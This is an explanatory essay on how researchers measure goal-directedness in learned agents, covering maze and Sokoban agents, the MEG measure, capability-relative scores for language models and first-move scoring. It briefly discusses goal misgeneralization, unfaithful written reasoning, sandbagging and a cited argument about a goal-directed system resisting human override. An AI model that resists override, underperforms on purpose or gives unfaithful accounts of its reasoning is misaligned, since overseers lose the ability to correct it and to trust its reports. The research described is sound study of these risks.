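# Whether learned agents are goal-directed: measuring first moves towards the goal and how they change across computation steps

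## Agents, goals and computation steps

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a stated goal explains an agent's behaviour. In machine learning the agent is usually a neural network, and its behaviour comes from training. A program rewards the network for certain results, such as finishing a maze or winning a game of chess, and adjusts it until those results become common. Agents trained this way often head for their goals very reliably, but they may do so without representing the goal internally or working out a route before they move. An agent may instead have learned a rule of thumb that led to the goal in every training maze.

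To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can look at the first move an agent makes from a given position, and at how its preference among moves changes while the network is still computing. A very small maze is enough to introduce the terms used in both measurements.

### A maze with one wall

In this example, an agent moves through a grid five squares wide and three high. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. The only wall fills the middle and bottom squares of the second column, so the agent must go through the top square of that column to reach the goal. On each turn, the agent tries to move one square up, down, left or right. It cannot leave the grid, and if it tries to move into the wall, it stays where it is.

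Without the wall, the trip would take four moves. With it, the trip takes six: up, four times right, down. The agent can also come down earlier, anywhere past the wall, in the same number of moves. The distance to the goal is the number of moves on the shortest legal path, so here it is six. From the start, only up and down are legal. Up is a goalward move because it reduces the distance from six to five. Down leads into a dead end in the bottom left corner, seven moves from the goal. Right is a direct move, meaning one that would bring the agent closer to the goal in a straight line if the wall were not there. Since the goalward move and the direct move differ here, an agent that chooses the goalward move first has at least not simply headed straight for the goal.

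The state consists of the positions of the agent, the goal and the wall squares at one moment. An action is one of the four moves. A policy assigns a probability to each action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s). For a trained agent, the network is the policy. If the network has a memory, its probabilities can depend on all its past observations as well as the current one.

Reward is a number that the agent receives from the environment after each action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on much larger grids with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every other ordinary step. Under this scheme, the six-move route earns 0.95 in total, and an agent that first visits the dead end and comes back earns 0.93. The return is the total of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.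 Guez and colleagues multiply each reward by 0.97 for every step of delay. Training makes an action more probable when the return that follows it is higher than the network's estimate, and less probable when it is lower. Reward therefore shapes the policy from outside the network by shifting action probabilities, but this does not settle whether the network learns to represent the goal.

### Processing without new information

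A network can compute in several rounds, called computation steps, between observing the maze and moving. There are four kinds of computation step, and all of them add processing but no new information from the environment.

The simplest kind of computation step is the layer. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that the previous one produced. Only the first layer receives the maze itself. Each layer normally has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the designer fixes the number of layers.

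A recurrent network contains a block that takes its own earlier output as input, so the block can run repeatedly. A tick is one pass through the block within a single turn of the environment. Every tick uses the same weights, so a researcher can in principle run more ticks per turn than the network had in training.

Thinking steps give an agent extra processing in whole turns. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define them as turns on which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action does not take effect. Guez and colleagues had earlier forced agents to take up to ten ineffective actions at the start of a puzzle. The method requires a network with memory and an environment that does not change while the agent waits. Without memory, the network would produce the same output each time it received the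 same observation. Guez and colleagues also trained agents on a simplified Pac-Man, where ghosts move through the maze, so a waiting agent sees something new on nearly every turn.

Language models can also take computation steps by writing. They produce text piece by piece, reading what they have already written as they produce each new piece. Given a description of the example maze, a model might write that the wall blocks the middle row and that the way round is over the top, and only then name its move. That passage draws only on the original description and the model's own processing. Unlike the other kinds of computation step, writing leaves a record that people can read, but the record is not always faithful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which language models followed an obvious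 shortcut to a wrong answer and gave a plausible justification that left out the shortcut.

The four kinds of computation step can nest inside one another. A thinking step may contain several ticks, a tick may run through several layers, and every piece of written reasoning requires a full pass through a language model's layers. A claim that an agent improves "with more computation" therefore needs a unit, such as ticks or layers. All four kinds are useful for measurement because the agent receives no new information between steps. If an agent in the example maze favours moving right at an early computation step and up at a later one, the change must come from its own processing. That processing could be planning, or it could be stepwise refinement, in which a preference improves from step to step although the network never compares the predicted consequences of different moves.

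### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Much of the detailed evidence on this question comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used an eight-by-eight board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. The level ends when all four boxes are on targets, or after roughly 120 steps.

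The rewards are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for completing the level and −0.01 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues report a step penalty of −0.1 in their set-up, so total rewards from the two studies are not comparable without a correction.

Sokoban is hard because boxes can't be pulled. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. The effect of a wrong push may not become apparent until many moves later. In the example maze, by contrast, a wrong first move only adds two steps, which lowers the reward by 0.02.

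Guez and colleagues published a large collection of levels in three grades. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from a generator. The "medium" levels are ones that a small trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels are ones that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten. The "hard" label therefore reflects an earlier network's failures, not distance from the solution.

Guez and colleagues built an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An encoder first turns the observation into a grid of numbers, which goes to a stack of recurrent layers called ConvLSTMs. Each layer stores a short list of numbers for every square of the board (32 numbers per square in the agent of Bush and colleagues) and updates each square's list from that square and its immediate neighbours. The memory therefore keeps the layout of the board, with information about the top left square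 stored at the top left, which makes the network much easier to inspect. Local updates alone would spread information slowly, so each layer also receives a summary of its own activity across the whole board.

The stack runs several times before each action. Write i for the encoded observation and sₙ for the contents of the stack's memory after n ticks. Then

sₙ = f(i, sₙ₋₁), for n = 1, 2, …, N,

where s₀ is whatever the previous turn left behind. Both f and i stay the same from tick to tick, so only the memory changes. The top layer's output also feeds into the bottom layer on the next tick. After the last tick, and only then, an output head converts the result into action probabilities, while another head estimates the return.

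DRC(D, N) stands for a network with D layers and N ticks. The most studied version is DRC(3,3), which Taufeeque and colleagues count as performing nine sequential layers of computation before each action. Five thinking steps at the start of a level add fifteen ticks, or forty-five layer updates. Bush and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) on 250 million steps of play, after which it solved 97.3% of unfiltered levels it had not seen in training. Thinking steps let it solve more of the harder levels.

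Researchers call the DRC agent model-free because it has no component built to predict the next board and no search routine that tries out moves. If it plans, it must have learned to do so during training, using general-purpose components.

### Two agents, one first move

Back in the example maze, imagine two agents that both start by going up.

One agent plans its route by predicting where the top and bottom paths lead. It finds that the bottom row runs into the wall, so it goes up. The other agent was trained only on mazes with the gap at the top, and it learned to climb to the top row, go right until it is above the goal, and then come down. This is a reactive policy, which maps the situation to an action without predicting or comparing consequences. Both agents take the same six moves and earn the same 0.95, so we can't tell them apart by watching them in this maze.

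If the wall is moved up by one square, it fills the top and middle squares of the second column and leaves the gap at the bottom. The distance to the goal is still six, but the first move towards the goal is now down. The planning agent goes down, while the habitual agent still goes up and then pushes against the wall until its time runs out. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on the DRC agent. They added a wall in the middle of a level, and the route they decoded from the network changed to avoid it.

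If the habitual agent had trained on both positions of the wall, it could have learned to go up when the gap is at the top and down when the gap is at the bottom. It would then pass the test with just these two rules, without predicting anything. Guez and colleagues base part of their case on puzzles like Sokoban, which have so many possible layouts that a simple learned mapping will struggle to cover them all, whereas a planner can compute an answer for the current one. Success on new layouts is therefore better evidence of planning in a rich puzzle than in a toy maze. It is still not proof, because a habit can be more general than the person testing it supposes.

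Moving the wall also does not show which target the agent is trying to reach. A planner that always heads for the top right corner of the grid would go up in the original maze and down when the wall has moved, just as the goal-seeking planner does. Moving the goal distinguishes the two planners. If the goal is in the bottom left corner of the original maze, directly below the start, the goal-seeking planner goes down while the other planner still goes up.

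### What carries over to new situations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They saw the same pattern in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right towards a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level in training, so the agent learned to reach the end and mostly passed the coin by when it was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting does nothing sensible.

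More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal, but the amount of variety needed depends on the game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved how well the agent learned to pursue it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy for cheese until that region was quite large.

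Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their experiments do not show that the agents planned. The networks were feedforward, with no ticks or memory, and a good enough set of habits might have taken the agents to the corner.

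Planning would make an agent with the wrong goal more likely to reach it when its surroundings change. If a wall is moved, for example, a planning agent would still reach the wrong corner, while a habitual agent would get stuck. Ngo and colleagues argue similarly that if an agent plans with a learned model of the world but evaluates outcomes with a systematic bias, improving the model only makes the agent more competent at reaching the wrong outcomes. They add that a single network without an explicit model could in principle also plan towards goals of its own, and in 2022 they called the extent to which existing networks do so an open question.

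Nobody can test an agent in every maze, but knowing how it picks its moves gives some basis for predicting what it will do in untested ones. Guez and colleagues ask what we should say of a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they choose to judge planning by behaviour. That seems right for the mazes already tested, where the imitation and the planner do the same thing and one could argue that their inner workings don't matter. Even when an agent is known to plan, predictions about it have limits, because it plans well only where its forecasts are accurate. An agent that had never met a one-way door could plan a route through one from the wrong side.

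## Choosing a definition of goal-directedness

Researchers have based definitions of goal-directedness on three ways a goal can explain an agent's behaviour. Knowing the goal may let an observer predict what the agent will do. The goal may account for how fully the agent uses its abilities. Or it may be part of the process that produces the behaviour, because the agent represents the goal and picks actions by predicting whether they lead there. The same agent can meet one definition and not another. In the example maze, an observer who knows the goal can predict every move of the habitual agent, but the agent never predicts where a move will take it, so it meets the first definition and not the third.

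### Predicting the agent's actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is defined relative to a stated utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues this utility function than by giving every action the same probability.

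A utility function does not predict actions by itself, because agents differ in how well they pursue it. If the prediction assumed perfect play, a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that an agent could reach and, for each level, take the most random policy that reaches it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. In a setting like a maze, all these policies have the form

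π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is roughly the utility to expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on in the same noisy way, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β is called the rationality parameter, and it sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ],

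where k is the number of available actions and E_π is an average over the states and actions that the agent's own policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The policy is uniform when β is zero, approaches the best policy as β grows, and prefers worse actions to better ones when β is negative. Because the maximum includes negative values of β, an agent that reliably avoids the goal can score as high as one that reliably reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. They also describe a signed version, which makes the score negative whenever the agent earns less utility than a random policy would.

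### One decision by hand

At the start of the example maze, up is the only goalward move. Suppose an agent goes up 70% of the time and tries each of the other three moves 10% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for the goalward move and 0 for the rest. The best-fitting β is ln 7, or about 1.95, and with that value π_β matches the agent's probabilities exactly. When the agent goes up, the goal-based prediction had given that move a probability of 0.7, against 0.25 for the uniform guess. When the agent does anything else, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.25. The average gain is

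0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45 nats.

An agent that always went up would score ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for one choice among four moves. Without the sign correction, an agent that never went up and divided its moves evenly among the other three would score 0.29, twice the score of an agent that goes up half the time (0.14). The signed version is therefore better for first moves.

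The score doesn't depend on which wrong moves the agent makes. If the agent went up 70% of the time and tried to move right, into the wall, the other 30%, it would still score 0.45, because this utility function assigns the same utility to all three wrong moves. Testing whether the agent favors direct moves requires counting those moves separately.

The score for a route is the sum of the gains from its individual decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Scores from mazes with routes of different lengths are comparable only after dividing each by its number of decisions. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, because if all the rewards double, the best-fitting β halves.

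Computing MEG requires a utility function, a simulator for trying other policies, and either the agent's action probabilities or many recorded runs. The procedure starts with some value of β and compares the average utility of π_β with the agent's. It raises β if the agent's average is higher and lowers it if the agent's is lower, until the two match.

When nobody knows which utility function to test, MacDermott and colleagues take the maximum over a class of utility functions as well as over β. The class can be very small, such as every way of valuing "got the cheese" against "did not get the cheese". It can also be a neural network that assigns a utility to each state, with its weights adjusted to fit the agent's behaviour. A search over network weights can stop before it finds the best fit, so the result is only a lower bound on the maximum.

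### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In one experiment, they took policies that choose at random some of the time and otherwise choose the best action. In the other, they kept the policy optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to four. These are some of the scores, in nats:

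| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random choices | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random choices | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random choices | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random choices | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Both scores fall towards zero as choices become more random, as one would hope. A larger goal also lowers the known-utility score, even though every policy in that experiment is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. However, the score rises slightly when the goal grows from three squares to four, which does not fit this explanation.

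The known-utility score is 37.8 for an optimal policy and 2.4 for one that chooses at random a tenth of the time. That drop is surprisingly steep if the two experiments are otherwise alike. It probably comes from using a single β for every decision. A high β makes serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, almost impossible, but a policy with random lapses makes them as readily as minor ones. The fitted β must therefore be much lower, which underestimates how good the agent's other choices are. An agent can thus have a low MEG because its mistakes are serious, even if they are rare.

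### Using the abilities an agent has

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69. But suppose the mouse finds cheese by smell, and its nose is right only 80% of the time. Then its score is low because its nose is unreliable, even though it is doing as well as it can.

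Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two. (Tom Everitt is also a co-author of the MEG paper.) They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they measure it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

R_actual is the agent's average return on the task, and R_random is the return from choosing at random. R_capable is the return the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. The mouse with the unreliable nose scores 1. A score above 1 shows that the measurer has underestimated the agent's abilities.

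Finding R_capable is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks, test the model on each subtask alone, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did alone. Their tasks use three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height.

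To find out how well a model can estimate heights, they gave it a separate task in which it only had to measure one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations using its recorded errors. Each simulation added some of these errors to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and calculated their tower's true height. As an invented example, if random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm, the model's score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

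The model also did three other tasks. In the cognitive-effort task, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear. The combined task hid the heights again, so the model had to measure the blocks, choose how to divide them and build the towers.

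Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. According to a commentary on the forum GreaterWrong headed *GDM paper*, those two scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. The commentary concludes instead that the tasks are nearly saturated, so they cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed.

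A visible cause of the shortfall was that every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. Long inputs do not fully explain this, since the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one continuous conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but not to the level its measuring ability would allow.

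This method needs a task that splits into parts, a way to predict the result from those parts, and an agent that will do each part on request. It works for language models but not for a network trained only to run mazes, because nobody can ask that network to find the walls and then stop. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the subtasks. If it underperforms there too, R_capable comes out too low and the score too high. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity.

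### Goals inside the agent

Neither measure requires the agent to contain anything resembling a goal, but a definition from Ngo and colleagues does. They say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent built from three learned models. One estimates the current state, another predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the third predicts the reward in a state. Before each action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and shifts its search towards the better sequences. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes meet the definition. Researchers know where to look for them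 because the designers made the reward model a separate component.

A DRC agent or a language model has no such component, so any outcomes, predictions and preferences must be spread through the network's ordinary activity. Ngo and colleagues cite some evidence that these can arise this way. In a simple car-racing game, for instance, agents trained only for reward also learned to predict the results of their actions. The definition further requires that the network represent favoured outcomes and that its predictions about them affect what it does.

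Using this definition therefore requires access to the network's activations, a guess about what the network represents, and a way to change a representation and see whether behaviour changes with it. Showing that the network compares consequences, and does not merely refine a preference step by step, takes further work. But the definition can distinguish the planning agent from the habitual one in the example maze, although both get the maximum predictive score.

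### Whether the goal is in the eye of the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. In their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

In their technical cases, MEG is zero for every possible behaviour. If a grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true if the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. A score of zero seems acceptable here if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, which is how MacDermott and colleagues read it. They say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

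The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each added condition makes the goal more specific, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit every version. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to choose between a goal and the same goal with one more condition.

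They also object that the usual formal models describe a single agent acting in an environment that does not respond strategically. When two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. An observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other to interpret that move, and the computation quickly becomes intractable. This is a serious limit for agents that deal with people or other agents, but it hardly affects a lone agent in a maze or a Sokoban level.

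Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures on the grounds that different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe may have no common pattern to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to expect every network to store a goal in the same format. It is much weaker evidence against the probes in maze and Sokoban studies, which read the activations of one network while it plays and look for something specific, such as the square a box will move to next.

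In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why a goal-directed system might resist human override, Clark (2026) responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a measure defined relative to candidate utility functions makes the interpretation explicit. In the worked example, anyone who uses the same utility function, the same four moves and the same action probabilities will get 0.45 nats. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

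This deals with disagreement between observers who have agreed on the goal to test, but it does not help them choose that goal. Clark concedes that the measure can show that some utility function approximates the behaviour well, but not that this function is the agent's own. Clark's argument about override does not require identifying the agent's own function, because it is meant to hold for a wide range of goals. Predicting where an agent will go in a new maze does require it.

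The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues shows the gap. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the corner, so the same moves led towards both. Any measure of behaviour in those mazes must therefore give "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" the same score. Suppose the cheese is then placed elsewhere, so that one move leads towards the corner and a different move leads towards the cheese. If the agent moves towards the corner 70% of the time and makes each of the other moves 10% of the time, the score for the corner is still 0.45, but the score for the cheese is 0.07. In the signed version, the cheese's score is −0.07, which is negative because the agent moves towards the cheese less often than it would by chance.

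A well-chosen change to the maze can therefore distinguish between two goals that someone has thought to compare. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to changed environments for this reason, but leave it to future work. No series of changes will rule out every alternative goal. For example, an agent that passes a test separating cheese from corners could still be seeking yellow objects, and checking that would require another test.

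Searching over all utility functions does not remove the problem either. In CliffWorld with a goal of four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for and 35.4 for the best function the search found. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares describes it better than the reward that was set. In an extreme case, if the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, any deterministic agent gets the maximum score, whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

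Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is milder than their title. They are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. On that reading, their objection rules out the bare claim that an agent "is goal-directed" but allows a claim such as "this agent's first moves favour the cheese over the corner, in mazes where the two differ".

### Matching the definition to the purpose

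The predictive definition is the natural starting point for agents in mazes and Sokoban because the goal is known, the simulator is available, and the measurement applies to a single first move as well as to a whole route. It suits questions about how strongly an agent favours its goal and in which positions. Researchers should name the rival goals in advance and include positions where the best move depends on the goal. The version with an unknown utility function is better for suggesting rival goals than for confirming one.

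The capability-relative definition is useful when a language model does worse than expected and someone needs to know whether it cannot do the task or is not fully trying. The commentary on GreaterWrong suggests using it to check whether an evaluation has drawn out a model's full ability, and to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The definition would be a poor way to compare two maze agents.

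Predicting what an agent will do far from its training requires the internal definition, because habits and plans that look alike in familiar mazes lead to different moves in new ones. This definition is also the hardest to satisfy, and it works best alongside a behavioural measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two, which makes it possible to judge an agent's moves against its own decoded representation of the grid. But a probe that finds the goal's position inside a network shows only that the information is there. Testing whether the agent acts on that information requires measuring its moves, beginning with the first.

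## Scoring the first move

The first-move score is the share of starting positions from which an agent's first move is towards the goal. It is easy to collect because it needs only one decision per position. It is harder to decide which moves count as correct and to work out what an agent would score by chance.

### From a map to a score

The procedure begins with a set of starting positions, which in a small grid can be every open square. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) evaluated every pair of start and goal on 8×8 and 12×12 grids. In a larger maze a random sample is enough, but it should include positions where training episodes did not begin, since the agent may have memorized the first moves from its usual starting positions.

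The next step is to compute the distance to the goal from every square. Breadth-first search does this in one pass by labelling the goal 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable square has a number. If the agent moves only up, down, left and right, each move to another square changes the number by exactly one. The goalward moves are those that lower it. There may be several, but in mazes without loops, such as those in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), there is only one.

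The experimenter then puts the agent on each starting square with its memory cleared, and records either its first move or the probability it gives to each move. Finally, the experimenter compares the result with the chance baseline, the score an agent choosing at random among legal moves would get from the same squares.

In the example maze, this baseline is 59%, not the 25% that people often assume because there are four moves. It is the share of legal moves that are goalward, averaged over the maze's twelve possible starting squares. At the left end of the middle row, one of the two legal moves is goalward. At the top of the third column, two of three are, and directly to the left of the goal, one of four is. In the bottom left corner, the only legal move is goalward, so even a random agent gets it right.

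All this assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that saw only the four squares next to them. It therefore computed each shortest path on the map the agent had uncovered so far, treating unseen squares as free. Up and down are both goalward at the start of the example maze under this rule, because the agent cannot yet see that the bottom row is a dead end.

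### Correcting for chance

Write p for the agent's share of goalward first moves and c for the chance baseline. The corrected score is

(p − c) / (1 − c).

This measure is 1 for an agent whose first move is always towards the goal, 0 for one that performs at chance, and negative for one that performs below chance. It has the same form as the measure Everitt and colleagues use for language models, except that the ceiling here is a perfect score rather than the agent's estimated ability.

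In an invented example, an agent makes a goalward first move from 130 of 200 starting positions, or 65%. The 95% interval is about plus or minus 7 points, since 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.066. If the chance baseline is 40%, the corrected score is (0.65 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.42, with an interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.53. An agent that always made a goalward move from 42% of positions and moved at random from the rest would get this score on average. With the 59% baseline of the example maze, the same 65% would give only 0.15.

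The interval assumes that the 200 positions are independent. They aren't if they come from ten mazes, because misreading one wall can cause wrong first moves from many positions. Resampling whole mazes gives a safer interval. A claim about a training method, rather than one trained network, also requires testing several networks. Dash trained twenty networks the same way on an open 8×8 grid, and their success rates ranged from 26% to 67%.

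Success rates often need no correction for chance. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) used a random policy as the floor for goal-reaching in a maze, and it scored 0.00. A random policy almost never completes a long route, but its first move is often towards the goal. The study also used a shortest-path oracle as a ceiling, which is worth copying because if the oracle scores below 100% on first moves, the scoring has a bug.

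### Why only one move

Scoring every move along a route gives more data, but the agent's earlier moves then partly determine which positions it is scored on. An agent that makes an early mistake goes on to positions that a better agent never reaches. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares makes every second move towards the goal, so its score gets closer to 50% the longer it is stuck. Scoring only first moves tests every agent on the same positions, and an error in one doesn't affect the next.

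The drawback of scoring only the first move is that it gives weak evidence of whether the agent will reach the goal. Suppose an agent in the example maze moves towards the goal from every square except the top of the second column, where it goes left. Its first-move score is 11 out of 12, or 92%. But every route from the left side passes through that square, so from four of the twelve starts the agent ends up moving back and forth between two squares forever. The language models tested by Luo and colleagues did something similar. Depending on the model, 32.5% to 81.2% of runs contained a loop in which the agent alternated between two actions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose a best move at about 41% of the decision points tested, but it reached the goal in under 13% of runs.

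If an agent has no memory or randomness, its first moves from all squares determine its whole route from any start. Dash analysed trained agents by drawing an arrow from each square to the next and following the arrows. If no arrow from a neighbouring square leads into the goal, no start can succeed. Dash also tested a rule that predicts low success for a goal when at most half of its neighbouring squares lead into it. In the main experiment, the rule was right for 92% of the goals it flagged. Good moves near the goal were not enough for success, because some distant squares led into cycles or dead stops.

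Following the first-move arrows from square to square doesn't reliably predict the path of an agent with memory, because the agent may move differently the second time it stands on a square. A first-move score also doesn't measure whether the agent notices a mistake and recovers. A DRC agent may play worse on its first move than later, because its memory is still empty and it has had only one turn's worth of computation steps.

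When the agent must first complete a subgoal, such as fetching the key to a locked door, the shortest route may begin by moving away from the goal. The distance to the goal must then depend on whether the agent holds the key as well as on where it is. Even so, one step towards the key doesn't show that the agent will go on to use it.

### Goalward and direct moves

In open space, the goalward moves and the direct moves are the same, so actions can be scored by squared straight-line distance. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model* (Nakamura and Katori, 2026) uses this method. Its network starts in the centre of a 5×5 grid and has to reach one of eight squares on the edge. Only the four corner squares are blocked, and no shortest route needs to go around them. A move that reduces the squared distance to the goal gets a reward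 of 0.1, and any other move gets a penalty of 0.3. Nakamura and Katori note that, among valid moves, the same moves also reduce the distance counted in rows and columns.

The same rule would fail in the example maze. At the start, the squared distance is 16. Going up or down raises it to 17, and pushing right against the wall leaves it at 16. No available move reduces it, so no move counts as correct, and the rule penalises an agent for going up even though that is the only route to the goal.

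A straight-line rule can also make a poor navigator look good. In the example maze, an agent that ignores walls and picks at random among the direct moves makes a goalward first move 79% of the time, because most starts lie beyond the wall. Detecting this requires starts where the direct moves and the goalward moves differ. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, picked out such cases in a U-shaped maze. They compared learned distances with true ones on 100,128 pairs of positions, and separately examined 2,336 pairs where heading straight for the goal conflicts with the best first move. On those pairs, the distance learned by their method fell in a correct first direction 70.9% of the time, against 64.7% for the standard method. The gap is weak evidence that one method is better, because the test measured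 the learned distance rather than the agents' moves, and the standard method's result varied by about 10 points between training runs. Examining these pairs separately is still the right design, because an average over all pairs would have hidden them.

An agent can prefer direct moves even though it plans. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that a planner that steers by distance to the final goal can stall even if all its predictions are exact. Their planner lives on a parabola, with its position given by c(s) = (s, s²), and the goal is c(2), the point (2, 4). Each action adds between 0 and 1/8 to s. The planner considers every possible block of five actions, predicts exactly where each block ends, and carries out the one that ends closest to the goal. The squared straight-line distance to the goal is

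D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

At s = −1, D is 18. The only path to the goal runs down to the bottom of the curve and up the other side, and D rises at first along it. A full block takes the planner to s = −3/8, where D is about 20.5, and every smaller advance also increases D. The best block is therefore five zeros, which keeps D at 18. Because the planner hasn't moved, it picks the same block again, forever. The same happens from every start between −3/2 and −1. If the planner can also move backwards, it moves back to about s = −1.71, where D has a local minimum, and stops there.

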